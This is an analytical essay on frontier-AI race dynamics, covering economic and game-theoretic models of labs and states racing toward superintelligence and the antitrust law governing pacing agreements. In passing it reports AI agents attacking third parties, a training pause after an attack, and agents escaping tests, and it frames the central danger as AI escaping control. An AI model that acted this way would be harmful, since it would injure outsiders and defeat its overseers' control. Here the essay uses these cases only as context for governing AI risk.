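The economist Li Gan (2026) tries to quantify the argument in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge grows month by month and makes every later stage less dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out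 the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

The starting figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three labs each put half their computing power into capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. These figures are judgments, and Gan presents them as an illustration.

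Gan measures danger as accumulated hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers that sum by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which a lab discounts later income, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of all the value at stake. With three labs, r at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the sum is 0.0075 plus 0.075, or about 0.083. Under a common rule only r remains, because the prize goes to one of the labs whatever the pace and the labs together count all of the danger. So a racing lab demands 33 times as much safety from a month of delay.

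| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The gap between 75 and 6 percent comes from the contest for the prize and from each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, but removing it after the neglect closes only 39 percent, because the two causes multiply each other. The average of these two figures is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, and the neglect explains more of the gap than the contest does.

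Gan assumed the racing speed and then chose the value of κ that would produce it, so these shares show how much the prize would have to matter if labs were really that fast. They do not prove that labs race for the prize. The common rule is the pace that maximises the labs' joint payoff, which is close to what economists say a cartel does. The model leaves out prices, what customers lose from waiting and what the public loses in a catastrophe. A rule that takes almost all computing power away from capability research for nearly six years is also far stricter than anything Amodei has suggested. The 12-month limit is closer to the current debate, and it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

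The number of labs also affects the risk. Two racing labs put 11 percent of their computing power into research, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four put in 95 percent, with an 81 percent chance. The members of a pact could cite this as a safety reason for keeping newcomers out, which would also benefit them commercially.

Gan also finds that openness could have the same effect as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them together and raise the danger too. The labs would then voluntarily slow to the pace they would have set by coordinating. Gan calls this "open source in its ideal form", but it is quite different from releasing an open-weight model, which a developer does after training and without necessarily explaining how it made the model. Gan notes that real releases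 fall short of the ideal because they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published. Gan's model also treats the danger as AI escaping control, so it does not cover misuse of downloaded AI models.

Safety standards without a limit on speed reduce risk less. When every lab's safety research rises to 25 percent of its computing power in Gan's model, the labs race harder and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord, which lets each company set its own pace, will not slow the race.

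In the model, delay helps only because researchers learn during the extra time. If they learned nothing, slowing down would raise the risk, since the world would spend longer with dangerous models. The calibration also fails when the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or its chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, because no value of κ then makes labs choose the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates. The labs in the model are identical and cannot change their pace as they go or choose to spend more on safety, whereas a real lab could do both if it saw its rival stumble.

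### When rival states would stop

A race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, models two rival states that can each either race towards superintelligence or pause. Most of its authors are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium. Two have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

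A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does win there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both sides. The authors base that figure on expert surveys. What each state does depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how uncertain both are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad it would be to lose control. Four situations can result:

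- In Safe Harmony, both states fear a catastrophe so much that they pause.
- In Preemption, both race because they fear the other's victory more.
- In Trust, each would pause if it were sure that the other would.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and neither state has much doubt that superintelligence can be built. By the paper's formulas, both race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races. Between those thresholds, they are in the Trust situation. If the loser would keep 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a pause is easier to reach when there is less to gain by winning.

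Trust is more hopeful than the worked example, in which a lab gained by speeding up even when it was certain its rivals would hold back. In Trust, a state prefers to keep its word if it is sure its rival will do the same, so reliable information might be enough to secure cooperation without a penalty.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would move the world towards a pause. Their evidence includes open letters, polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This shows growing concern, but a government can found a safety institute and still want to win the race. Their model has only two players, who each choose once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder. Each state in the model must either race or stop, so it leaves out pacing. They think a middle course, continuing with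 more safety, might be rational only in very specific circumstances.

### Could a lab simply slow down?

David Sacks, who by September was helping to lead the president's council of science advisers, answered Amodei's first essay with "go ahead". In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduced, he told Amodei and Altman that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow it whenever they liked, without a waiver or a new regulator. He wrote that caution was also good business, because the companies would be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers dislike unpredictable models.

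Sacks is right that a lab can slow down for a while. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, as Kahn (2026) noted in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Anthropic later chose a delay of at least six weeks. In the worked example, a lab holds back on its own once it expects the harm to itself to outweigh the gain from speed, and an attack by its own agents might well convince it of that.

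A long slowdown is harder for one lab to undertake alone. In Gan's model of three labs, if one cut its research to the coordinated level by itself, the other two would slow from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. One lab's restraint therefore helps about a quarter as much as a common rule. But by the model's formula, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to roughly one in eighty, which few boards would accept. If the prize were smaller, the rivals might speed up instead.

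A duopoly would not remove the problem either, since two labs still race in Gan's model, though less hard than three. Two labs could agree more easily, and Sacks seems to recommend that they do. He wrote that they could most easily avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to. But an agreement brings in antitrust law. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the claim that this could harm paying subscribers. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reported that the complaint was built from the companies' public statements. The suit may fail, but the legal worry was genuine.

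Sacks's point about customers and liability also has a gap. The New Indian Express pointed out that OpenAI's agents attacked third parties, so customers had no particular reason to punish the company. A court can make a company pay such victims, but only after the harm is done, and only up to what the company is worth. Liability therefore works better against an ordinary cyberattack than against the catastrophe Amodei fears.

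Sacks concluded that if the labs did not slow down, everyone would know that they were after regulatory capture or election-season manipulation. This test can't settle the matter, because a lab that sincerely wants to slow down but is afraid to do it alone would keep racing, just as a lab waiting for favourable rules would. Anthropic's delay in November does count in its favour, because the company did not wait for a law or a waiver.

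### Could anyone check?

Labs would be tempted to cheat on a joint promise, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* relies on embedded evaluators to guard against this. The evaluators might measure the share of computing power that goes to capability research, which is what the common rule limits in Gan's model. They could estimate it if they had access to a lab's records. A fall from 50 percent to almost nothing would be obvious. A lab could much more easily fake a promised cut from 50 to 45 percent, and even if it kept the promise, better methods could make its research faster than before.

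Checks don't have to be perfect to be useful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models AI agreements between states, with the value of cheating depending on how quickly the other side notices. If detection is rapid, the cheating state may have only an even chance of winning the race that follows. Suppose that winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement and that losing is worth nothing. Cheating is then worth the same as keeping the agreement, and any risk of catastrophe makes it worth less. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 80 percent, cheating would be worth 1.6 times as much as keeping the agreement, before counting that risk.

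Even with perfect measurement, the labs would still have to decide what pace is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about that. Zuckerberg, for example, thinks a month's delay is more dangerous than a release without prior review. A lab that thinks this way has no reason to join a slowdown voluntarily, so its rivals would have to slow down without it or ask the government to compel it.

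### Would rivals abroad stop?

Neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed Amodei's September essay. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quoted the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global AI governance. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and saw the arms race with China as the larger threat.

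The Leuven model supports the worry that the larger American lead Amodei wants would make Beijing less willing to slow down. In the model, a bigger gap makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard more determined to race. The New Indian Express therefore placed his essay in the Subversion situation. It argued that Beijing would stop only if it came to see a catastrophe as worse than it now does, and that export controls on chips do nothing to change its view. On that reasoning, the essay should have given more space to sharing incident data with China, which got one sentence, than to chips, which got three paragraphs.

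Winning the race may also be worth less than both governments assume. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that rivals can copy, steal or independently rediscover AI capabilities, and that several of them might reach advanced AI at about the same time. The winner would then have little lasting advantage. But an official who believes that second place means defeat may still accept a high risk of losing control of AI.

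American labs could still gain from an agreement that China refuses to join. In the worked example, the three members end at minus 10 if they hold back while the outsider races, and at minus 20 if they race too. That holds only if the members would lose nothing but some business by being overtaken. If a Chinese lead would be a disaster in itself, as the American government believes, the members can safely slow down only while they remain ahead. If their lead is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, a single wait of the length he proposes could use up a sixth to a half of it.

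## When an agreement between competitors is a cartel

Supporters of pacing want a promise that binds every lab at once, which is the kind of promise that competition law treats with the most suspicion. Whether it would make the labs a cartel depends mainly on what they agree to give up and who requires it, and much less on their motives.

### How a cartel works

The members of a cartel act together much as a monopolist would act alone. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs each of them $5 a unit to make. While they compete, each sells 50 units a year at $10 and makes a $250 profit. If they agree to sell only 35 each, the product becomes scarcer and the price rises to $13. Each firm's profit then rises to $280, while customers pay more for fewer units.

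Such a deal is hard to sustain. If one firm secretly sells 45 units, the price falls to $12. The cheating firm earns $315 and its partner earns $245, which is less than the partner made before the deal. The firms therefore need to detect and punish cheating. If the partner notices after a year and responds with two years of full competition, the cheating firm gains $35 in the first year and loses $60 over the next two, for a net loss of $25.

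The partners also need to keep newcomers out. Suppose a third firm can make the product for $10.50. It has no reason to enter while the price is $10, but at $13 it enters and sells 20 units. The price then falls to $11 and each partner's profit falls to $210, which is less than each would have made without the deal. Customers now buy 90 units rather than 70.

A cartel of AI labs would restrict the quality of models rather than the quantity. If no rival brings out a better model, a lab can go on charging for its old one and spend less on training the next. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would detect cheating. His September plan sets no penalty for it, but any lab that caught a rival could start racing again. A voluntary pact would not stop newcomers, but the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation that he also wants would hold back Chinese developers, who are the most likely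 to undercut the pact. Those measures would restrict entry even if their only purpose were security. Financial ties could also make cheating less tempting. Microsoft, for example, owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

An economist could therefore see a pacing agreement as much like a cartel. But a sincere safety pact needs many of the same mechanisms, because its members must also catch cheats and worry about outsiders. The difference is in how the agreement affects everyone else. In the two-firm example, the firms gain only because their customers lose. If frontier AI endangers people who never bought it, a slower pace could make both the public safer and the labs richer.

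### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a lab that slows down on its own does not violate it. Even the consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company in September accept this. The Associated Press reported that they object only to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

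Those alleging an agreement cite Amodei's essay, the approving replies that rival executives posted the same day, and the July letter from lab employees. That may not be enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that point to an actual agreement, because rivals often behave alike without one. The executives publicly endorsed an idea, but their reported statements set no speed, starting date or terms.

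The subscribers must also show that they were harmed. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default-search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have appeared. People who pay for Claude or Gemini would likewise have to show that better models would otherwise have reached them sooner.

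But a promise by one company can turn into an agreement. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start assisting it, if that rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). The legal researcher Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a company can stop competing by itself but can hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Once the two companies worked out the details, they might have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

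Courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. Some agreements are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking whether they did any harm or had a good reason. Price fixing, dividing up a market and bare restrictions on output usually fall into this group. For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason and compare how much the agreement harms competition with how much it helps. A joint research project that places minor restrictions on its members might pass this test.

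The choice between the two tests often decides the case, and judges have some freedom in making it. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to limits that American universities had placed on televised college football, because teams cannot play a sport without agreeing on some rules. It still struck the limits down. AI labs would find it harder to claim that their product depends on cooperation, since they have been building competing models for years. They could still argue that judges have too little experience with AI safety agreements to apply the per se rule to them.

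The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Private plaintiffs who win normally collect three times their losses. Even a friendly administration therefore can't promise the labs that they won't be sued.

### Can safety be a defence?

The Supreme Court considered a public safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its members from bidding against one another on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap, careless work and endanger the public with unsafe buildings and bridges.

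The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that judges applying the rule of reason ask whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress had settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. It observed that cars, drugs and many other products can also cause serious harm, and that an exception for dangerous goods would amount to repealing the law.

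Much of that reasoning applies to a pacing agreement, whose supporters also say that competition has become too dangerous. Felstead's June 2026 article on a coordinated pause suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. That difference is morally serious but doesn't help much in law. Victims of a collapsed bridge are often outsiders too, and harm to outsiders is the sort of consideration that the Court told judges to leave to Congress.

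The labs would do better to argue that an agreement improves competition. For example, if customers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, a shared test might help them compare products and might push the labs to compete on safety. The Court left room for professional rules of that kind. It is much harder to argue that an agreement to slow progress improves competition.

The ruling also explains why the dispute over Amodei's sincerity has little legal importance. Under the rule of reason, as AI Central notes, nobody has to prove that a safety rationale is insincere, and the engineers may well have believed theirs.

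### European law and two cases about car exhaust

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to American labs that sell in Europe. It bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and it lists limits on "technical development" as an example. The European Commission therefore wouldn't have to argue that slower AI development is a restriction of output in order to challenge an agreement to slow down.

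Unlike American law, Article 101 contains a written exemption. To qualify, an agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must be indispensable to achieving that benefit, and the companies must not be able to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

In 1999 the European Commission granted an antitrust exemption to an agreement among nearly all of Europe's washing-machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. Buyers would save on electricity, and everyone would benefit from less pollution. The decision is probably the most encouraging precedent for labs that want to withhold dangerous models together. But the manufacturers gave up their worst products and kept improving the rest, whereas a limit on the pace of AI development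 would hold back the labs' best models.

Antitrust authorities have twice accused car makers of holding back better technology. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four large American manufacturers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay equipment to reduce smog, partly by agreeing that none would install it before the others. The companies had presented their cooperation as a joint effort against pollution. They settled that autumn without admitting guilt. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, prohibited them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted their exchange of unpublished technical information.

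No court ruled on the smog allegations, so the case set no binding precedent. But it shows that the American government has treated a joint delay of technology as an antitrust violation even without price fixing. The comparison with AI is limited, because the car makers were accused of delaying safety equipment, while Amodei wants to delay technology he considers dangerous. A closer parallel would be an agreement among labs not to offer stronger safeguards than a common standard required.

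The European case went further. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings from 2009 to 2014 about AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. Each therefore knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

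This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because the question was new, so AI labs could not count on the same discount. Their pact would still differ from the AdBlue cartel in what it restricted. The Commission did not object to some of the car makers' other work, including a common filler neck for the tanks and shared quality standards for the fluid. The companies could standardise a good deal as long as they did not agree on how well their cars would perform.

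### Five possible agreements

The least risky agreement would be to share incident reports. If one lab's agents escape from a test, other labs can learn from a description of the fault that reveals nothing about prices or products. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for reports on AI incidents, but not for talks about the pace of development or release dates.

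Even incident reports can reveal too much, since rivals may learn from them how capable an unreleased model is and when it is likely to appear. The labs could remove such details or send their reports through an outside body. Officials also consider the purpose of the sharing. In April 2026, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that his staff monitored collaboration among AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Reporters had asked him about an effort by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Such an effort may protect the labs' property, but it is also aimed at competitors.

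A common test would usually be lawful too. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety evaluations on each other's public models in 2025. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects many joint research projects and standards bodies from the per se rule and, if they notify the government, from triple damages. But members could rig the test. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield steel-conduit manufacturers from antitrust liability after they packed a fire-safety association's meeting to vote against a rival product made of plastic. A lab that designed a common test so that a competitor's model would fail would run a similar risk.

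A common threshold for withholding releases is harder to judge. Holland & Knight imagine an agreement under which a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate must meet alignment requirements before its developer goes any further. If each lab must fix only its own model, the agreement resembles an ordinary product-safety standard, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The antitrust risk is greater if one lab's failure also stops the others.

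The pausing scheme of Alaga and Schuett has that feature. They describe four ways to run it, which Felstead assesses in turn:

- If each lab pauses voluntarily under public pressure, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk.
- If the labs sign a contract to pause together, they risk per se condemnation.
- If each lab signs separately with the same auditor, they have a better case for the rule of reason, but one lab's failed test still restricts another lab's output.
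- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Hiring the same auditor may protect labs from antitrust claims less than it appears to. In July 2026 an appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had given private data to the same pricing software and largely followed its recommendations. Another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas in 2025, so, as Legal 500 notes, the law is unsettled. Embedded evaluators are much less suspect than pricing software when they only inspect and report. Plaintiffs could draw a closer comparison to the casino hotels if several labs gave private data to METR and all let it decide when they could release a model.

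An agreed limit on pace is the clearest candidate for per se treatment, because the labs would be promising to release new technology later than competition would have forced them to. A provision for checking compliance makes the promise more credible and therefore more useful for safety, but it is also proof that the promise exists. Wording can make some difference. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with a joint investment in safety research that lets each lab set its own timetable. A court would view the joint investment far more favorably, but that investment would also do much less to slow the race.

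The last case, which none of the labs has proposed, is an agreement among several of them not to publish the weights of their models. Publishing weights is a way to compete because it gives customers a product they can run themselves, often without paying the developer. Rivals who agreed not to do this would resemble the engineers who agreed not to compete on price, and under *Professional Engineers*, the claim that published weights are dangerous would not justify the agreement. In Europe, the labs would have to show that nothing less than a joint refusal would work.

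The harm to customers would depend on who signed the agreement. They would lose little at first if the only members were labs that have never published the weights of their best models, but they would lose two important American sources of open-weight models if Meta and Nvidia joined. An outsider could keep publishing in either case. If the members also pressed hosting companies to refuse the outsider's models, they would add a boycott to the agreement, which would weaken their legal position.

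### When the government gives the order

A statute can make the same restraint lawful. In 1943 the Supreme Court considered a California programme that controlled the sale of much of the state's raisin crop to keep prices up. In economic terms, the growers had something very like a cartel, but the state had ordered the restriction, and the Court held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to apply to such a programme. A federal law that made every frontier developer wait 60 days would be even safer from antitrust challenge, because Congress can limit its own antitrust laws.

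Official encouragement does not exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price and later argued in their defence that government officials had known about the programme. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that tacit approval by officials gave the companies no immunity. If the signatories of the White House Accord later added a private agreement on pace, President Trump's endorsement would not protect them. Nor would having an official sit in on the talks, unless Congress had given that official the power to approve the result.

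Some industries regulate themselves under public supervision, as in the FINRA model. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed stockbrokers to charge fixed commissions because the Securities and Exchange Commission had authority over the rates and actively reviewed them. Twelve years earlier, the exchange had lost a case to two Texas brokers after making its members cut the brokers' private telephone connections without telling the brokers why. The Commission had no power to review that decision, so antitrust law applied.

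If a federal agency had to approve an AI standards body's rules, members who followed them would have a much stronger defence. If the body could shut out a small developer without giving reasons or allowing an appeal, it could lose in court as the exchange did. The government would supervise Google's FARO, but how much protection that gave would depend on which decisions the government could overturn.

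The *Noerr* doctrine, named after a 1961 case about railway companies that lobbied against truckers, also allows competitors such as the labs to jointly petition the government for a law, even if they hope to harm their rivals. The employees' July letter was largely a petition of this sort, so it is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Companies that lobby for a rule to keep newcomers out may be engaging in regulatory capture without breaking antitrust law.

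Similarly, under European law, companies escape Article 101 if national law leaves them no choice, but they remain responsible if a government merely encourages their conduct.

### The withdrawn guidelines

American companies once had official guidance on working with competitors, published by the Justice Department and the FTC in 2000. It set out "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally leave alone. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. Felstead thinks neither zone would have helped the frontier labs much. They are few and large, so a pact that included most of them would leave little independent competition.

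The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the law. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). On 23 February 2026, the FTC, by then led by Ferguson, and the Justice Department asked the public whether to replace the guidelines. In a comment published by the Mercatus Center, a former FTC general counsel called the inquiry "timely and welcome".

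The comment period closed in May. In early July, the agencies were still working on the revision, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance for AI. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

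Companies can also use the Justice Department's business review procedure to describe a particular plan and learn whether the department would be likely to challenge it. Woodward offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. This weakens the claim that antitrust law was the main obstacle to the labs working together on safety. Two days earlier, OpenAI's policy chief had said that his company had been discussing AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

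### Do the labs need an exemption?

Felstead wants Congress and the agencies to give the labs more certainty, though he opposes a general exemption. The cooperative research law does not cover agreements to restrict output, and one of his proposals is to amend it to cover safety pauses. The pauses would have to be temporary, transparent and open to review, and only a specific danger could trigger them.

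This amendment would spare the labs the per se rule and perhaps triple damages, but a court would still judge their agreement under the rule of reason. *Professional Engineers* suggests that the court would ignore the safety benefit. The labs could therefore still lose the case unless Congress also told judges to consider safety.

Another proposal, drafted by the Law Reform Institute, would create an antitrust exemption for exchanging "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. It follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies that exchange information about cyber threats. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a separate bill by Senators Banks and Schiff, introduced in July, that would create a narrow exemption for sharing threat information. Neither proposal would clearly permit an agreement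 on the pace of development. A lab might try to stretch the vague word "assistance" to cover one, although the Institute's draft would let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

Felstead's remaining suggestions need no new law. The agencies could promise to judge safety collaborations under the rule of reason, create a safe harbour for safety research, or encourage labs to request business reviews. These steps would be quicker than passing a statute, but they can't stop a private plaintiff from suing. According to Mondaq, courts may find official guidance persuasive, so it could still help a lab that is sued.

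Hanley and Rao, who call the exemption campaign a ruse, think the labs can hold safety talks without an exemption. Several people who have enforced competition law agree. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety and security, so no exemption is needed. Lina Khan, the former chair of the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, according to the summary of Miller's article. Ferguson is more hostile to the request for an exemption, which he likened to "moat-digging".

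The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Felstead wrote in 2025 that most safety collaborations would probably survive a challenge. He worried that expensive lawsuits would frighten companies away from lawful work, and the suit against the four AI companies, filed six days after Amodei's essay, shows that this worry was reasonable. But clear guidance would probably be enough for incident reports and common tests.

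Kanter's assurance does not cover an agreed limit on pace, and the agencies can't make one legal by publishing guidance. The labs would need Congress either to exempt their agreement or to impose the limit itself. Felstead calls a statutory duty to stop at specified capability thresholds "the cleanest solution", because it removes most of the antitrust problem. It also addresses Ferguson's objection to combining regulation with an exemption, since a binding limit on every developer would make the exemption largely unnecessary.

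Amodei's request was vague on this point. The Associated Press quoted him as wanting a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Permission to talk is much narrower than permission to act on what the talks produce. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to the summary of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. If that is accurate, their request was considerably broader than Amodei's.

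The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the big developers had shown they would not put safety first. The expert most open to an exemption wanted one, or at least guidance, for any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope. The Chamber did not say how many experts replied, so these replies are a sample of informed opinion rather than a poll.

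### Project Glasswing

Critics have also raised antitrust objections to cooperation unrelated to the pace of development. Project Glasswing is a consortium that Anthropic set up to find security flaws in critical infrastructure with Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. Members share technical information and get access to the model, which Anthropic has not released to the public. According to AI Central, an April article in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication based at the University of Chicago, argued that the arrangement could violate section 1. The article added that AI companies have a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting their models.

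The charge has some force, because a company with early access to Mythos can repair its software before a competitor knows about the flaw. But American law usually lets a company choose its customers, and if Anthropic alone decides who gets Mythos, section 1 does not apply. A plaintiff would need evidence that members had agreed to restrict competition, for example by keeping a particular rival out or withholding a repair from it. Past exaggerations are a reason to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos, but not evidence of such an agreement.

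### Which proposals are cartels

Of the actual proposals, the limit on progress in Amodei's September plan comes closest to a cartel in law, if the labs adopted it by private agreement. Sincere fear of a catastrophe would probably not be a defense in an American court. In Europe the labs could argue for an exemption, but they would have to prove that nothing milder would work. On the public evidence, they have not made such an agreement. A hypothetical agreement not to publish weights would also fit the legal meaning, and a common threshold for releases might, depending on whether one lab's failure could stop another lab from releasing its model.

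Amodei's November outline does not fit the legal definition of a cartel, because he now wants legislation, and companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Google's FARO would probably fall outside the definition too if Congress set it up and a public agency controlled its main decisions. The American Conservative warns that such regulation would create an "AI cartel", but it uses the word in a looser, political sense, for rules that burden newcomers more than incumbents. David Sacks meant something nearer to the legal sense, an agreement between competitors, when he told the labs to stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel" (in a post quoted by Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026).

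Some of the measures are not cartels in either sense. Anthropic delayed its own model without an agreement with its competitors. Labs that admit evaluators separately, or report incidents without revealing their commercial plans, remain free to compete. The White House Accord, as reported, does not restrict output or speed. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are designing could still become a cartel, depending on its rules, which they have not settled.

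## How shared rules could entrench the firms that shape them

A law that slows every frontier developer would not be a conspiracy, but it could protect the leading labs from competition better than a private pact, because newcomers would have to obey it too. The argument that such a law would entrench them has four premises:

- The leading labs will shape the rules.
- The rules will cost outsiders more than the labs, relative to their means.
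- Outsiders will therefore leave the market or never enter it.
- The gain in safety does not justify that loss, or gentler measures could achieve it.

All four conditions have to hold. Even a rule that Anthropic wrote in its entirety would not entrench anyone if newcomers could comply cheaply. A rule that does drive people out of business may still be right, as with laws that bar untrained people from performing surgery.

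### Why a company might want rules

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes its best-known claim, that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operated mainly for its benefit. Stigler reasoned that a few firms each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they lobby for it, while each of millions of customers loses too little to notice. He ranked control over the entry of new rivals high among the things industries want. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had admitted no new trunk airlines since 1938, an example Townhall now applies to AI.

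Stigler's own statistics show that incumbents, in this case railways, sometimes lost to farmers. In the early 1930s, American states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where trucks threatened railways less. Stigler's theory predicts that regulation will favour whichever group has the most at stake and the power to act, and that group need not be the oldest or largest firms.

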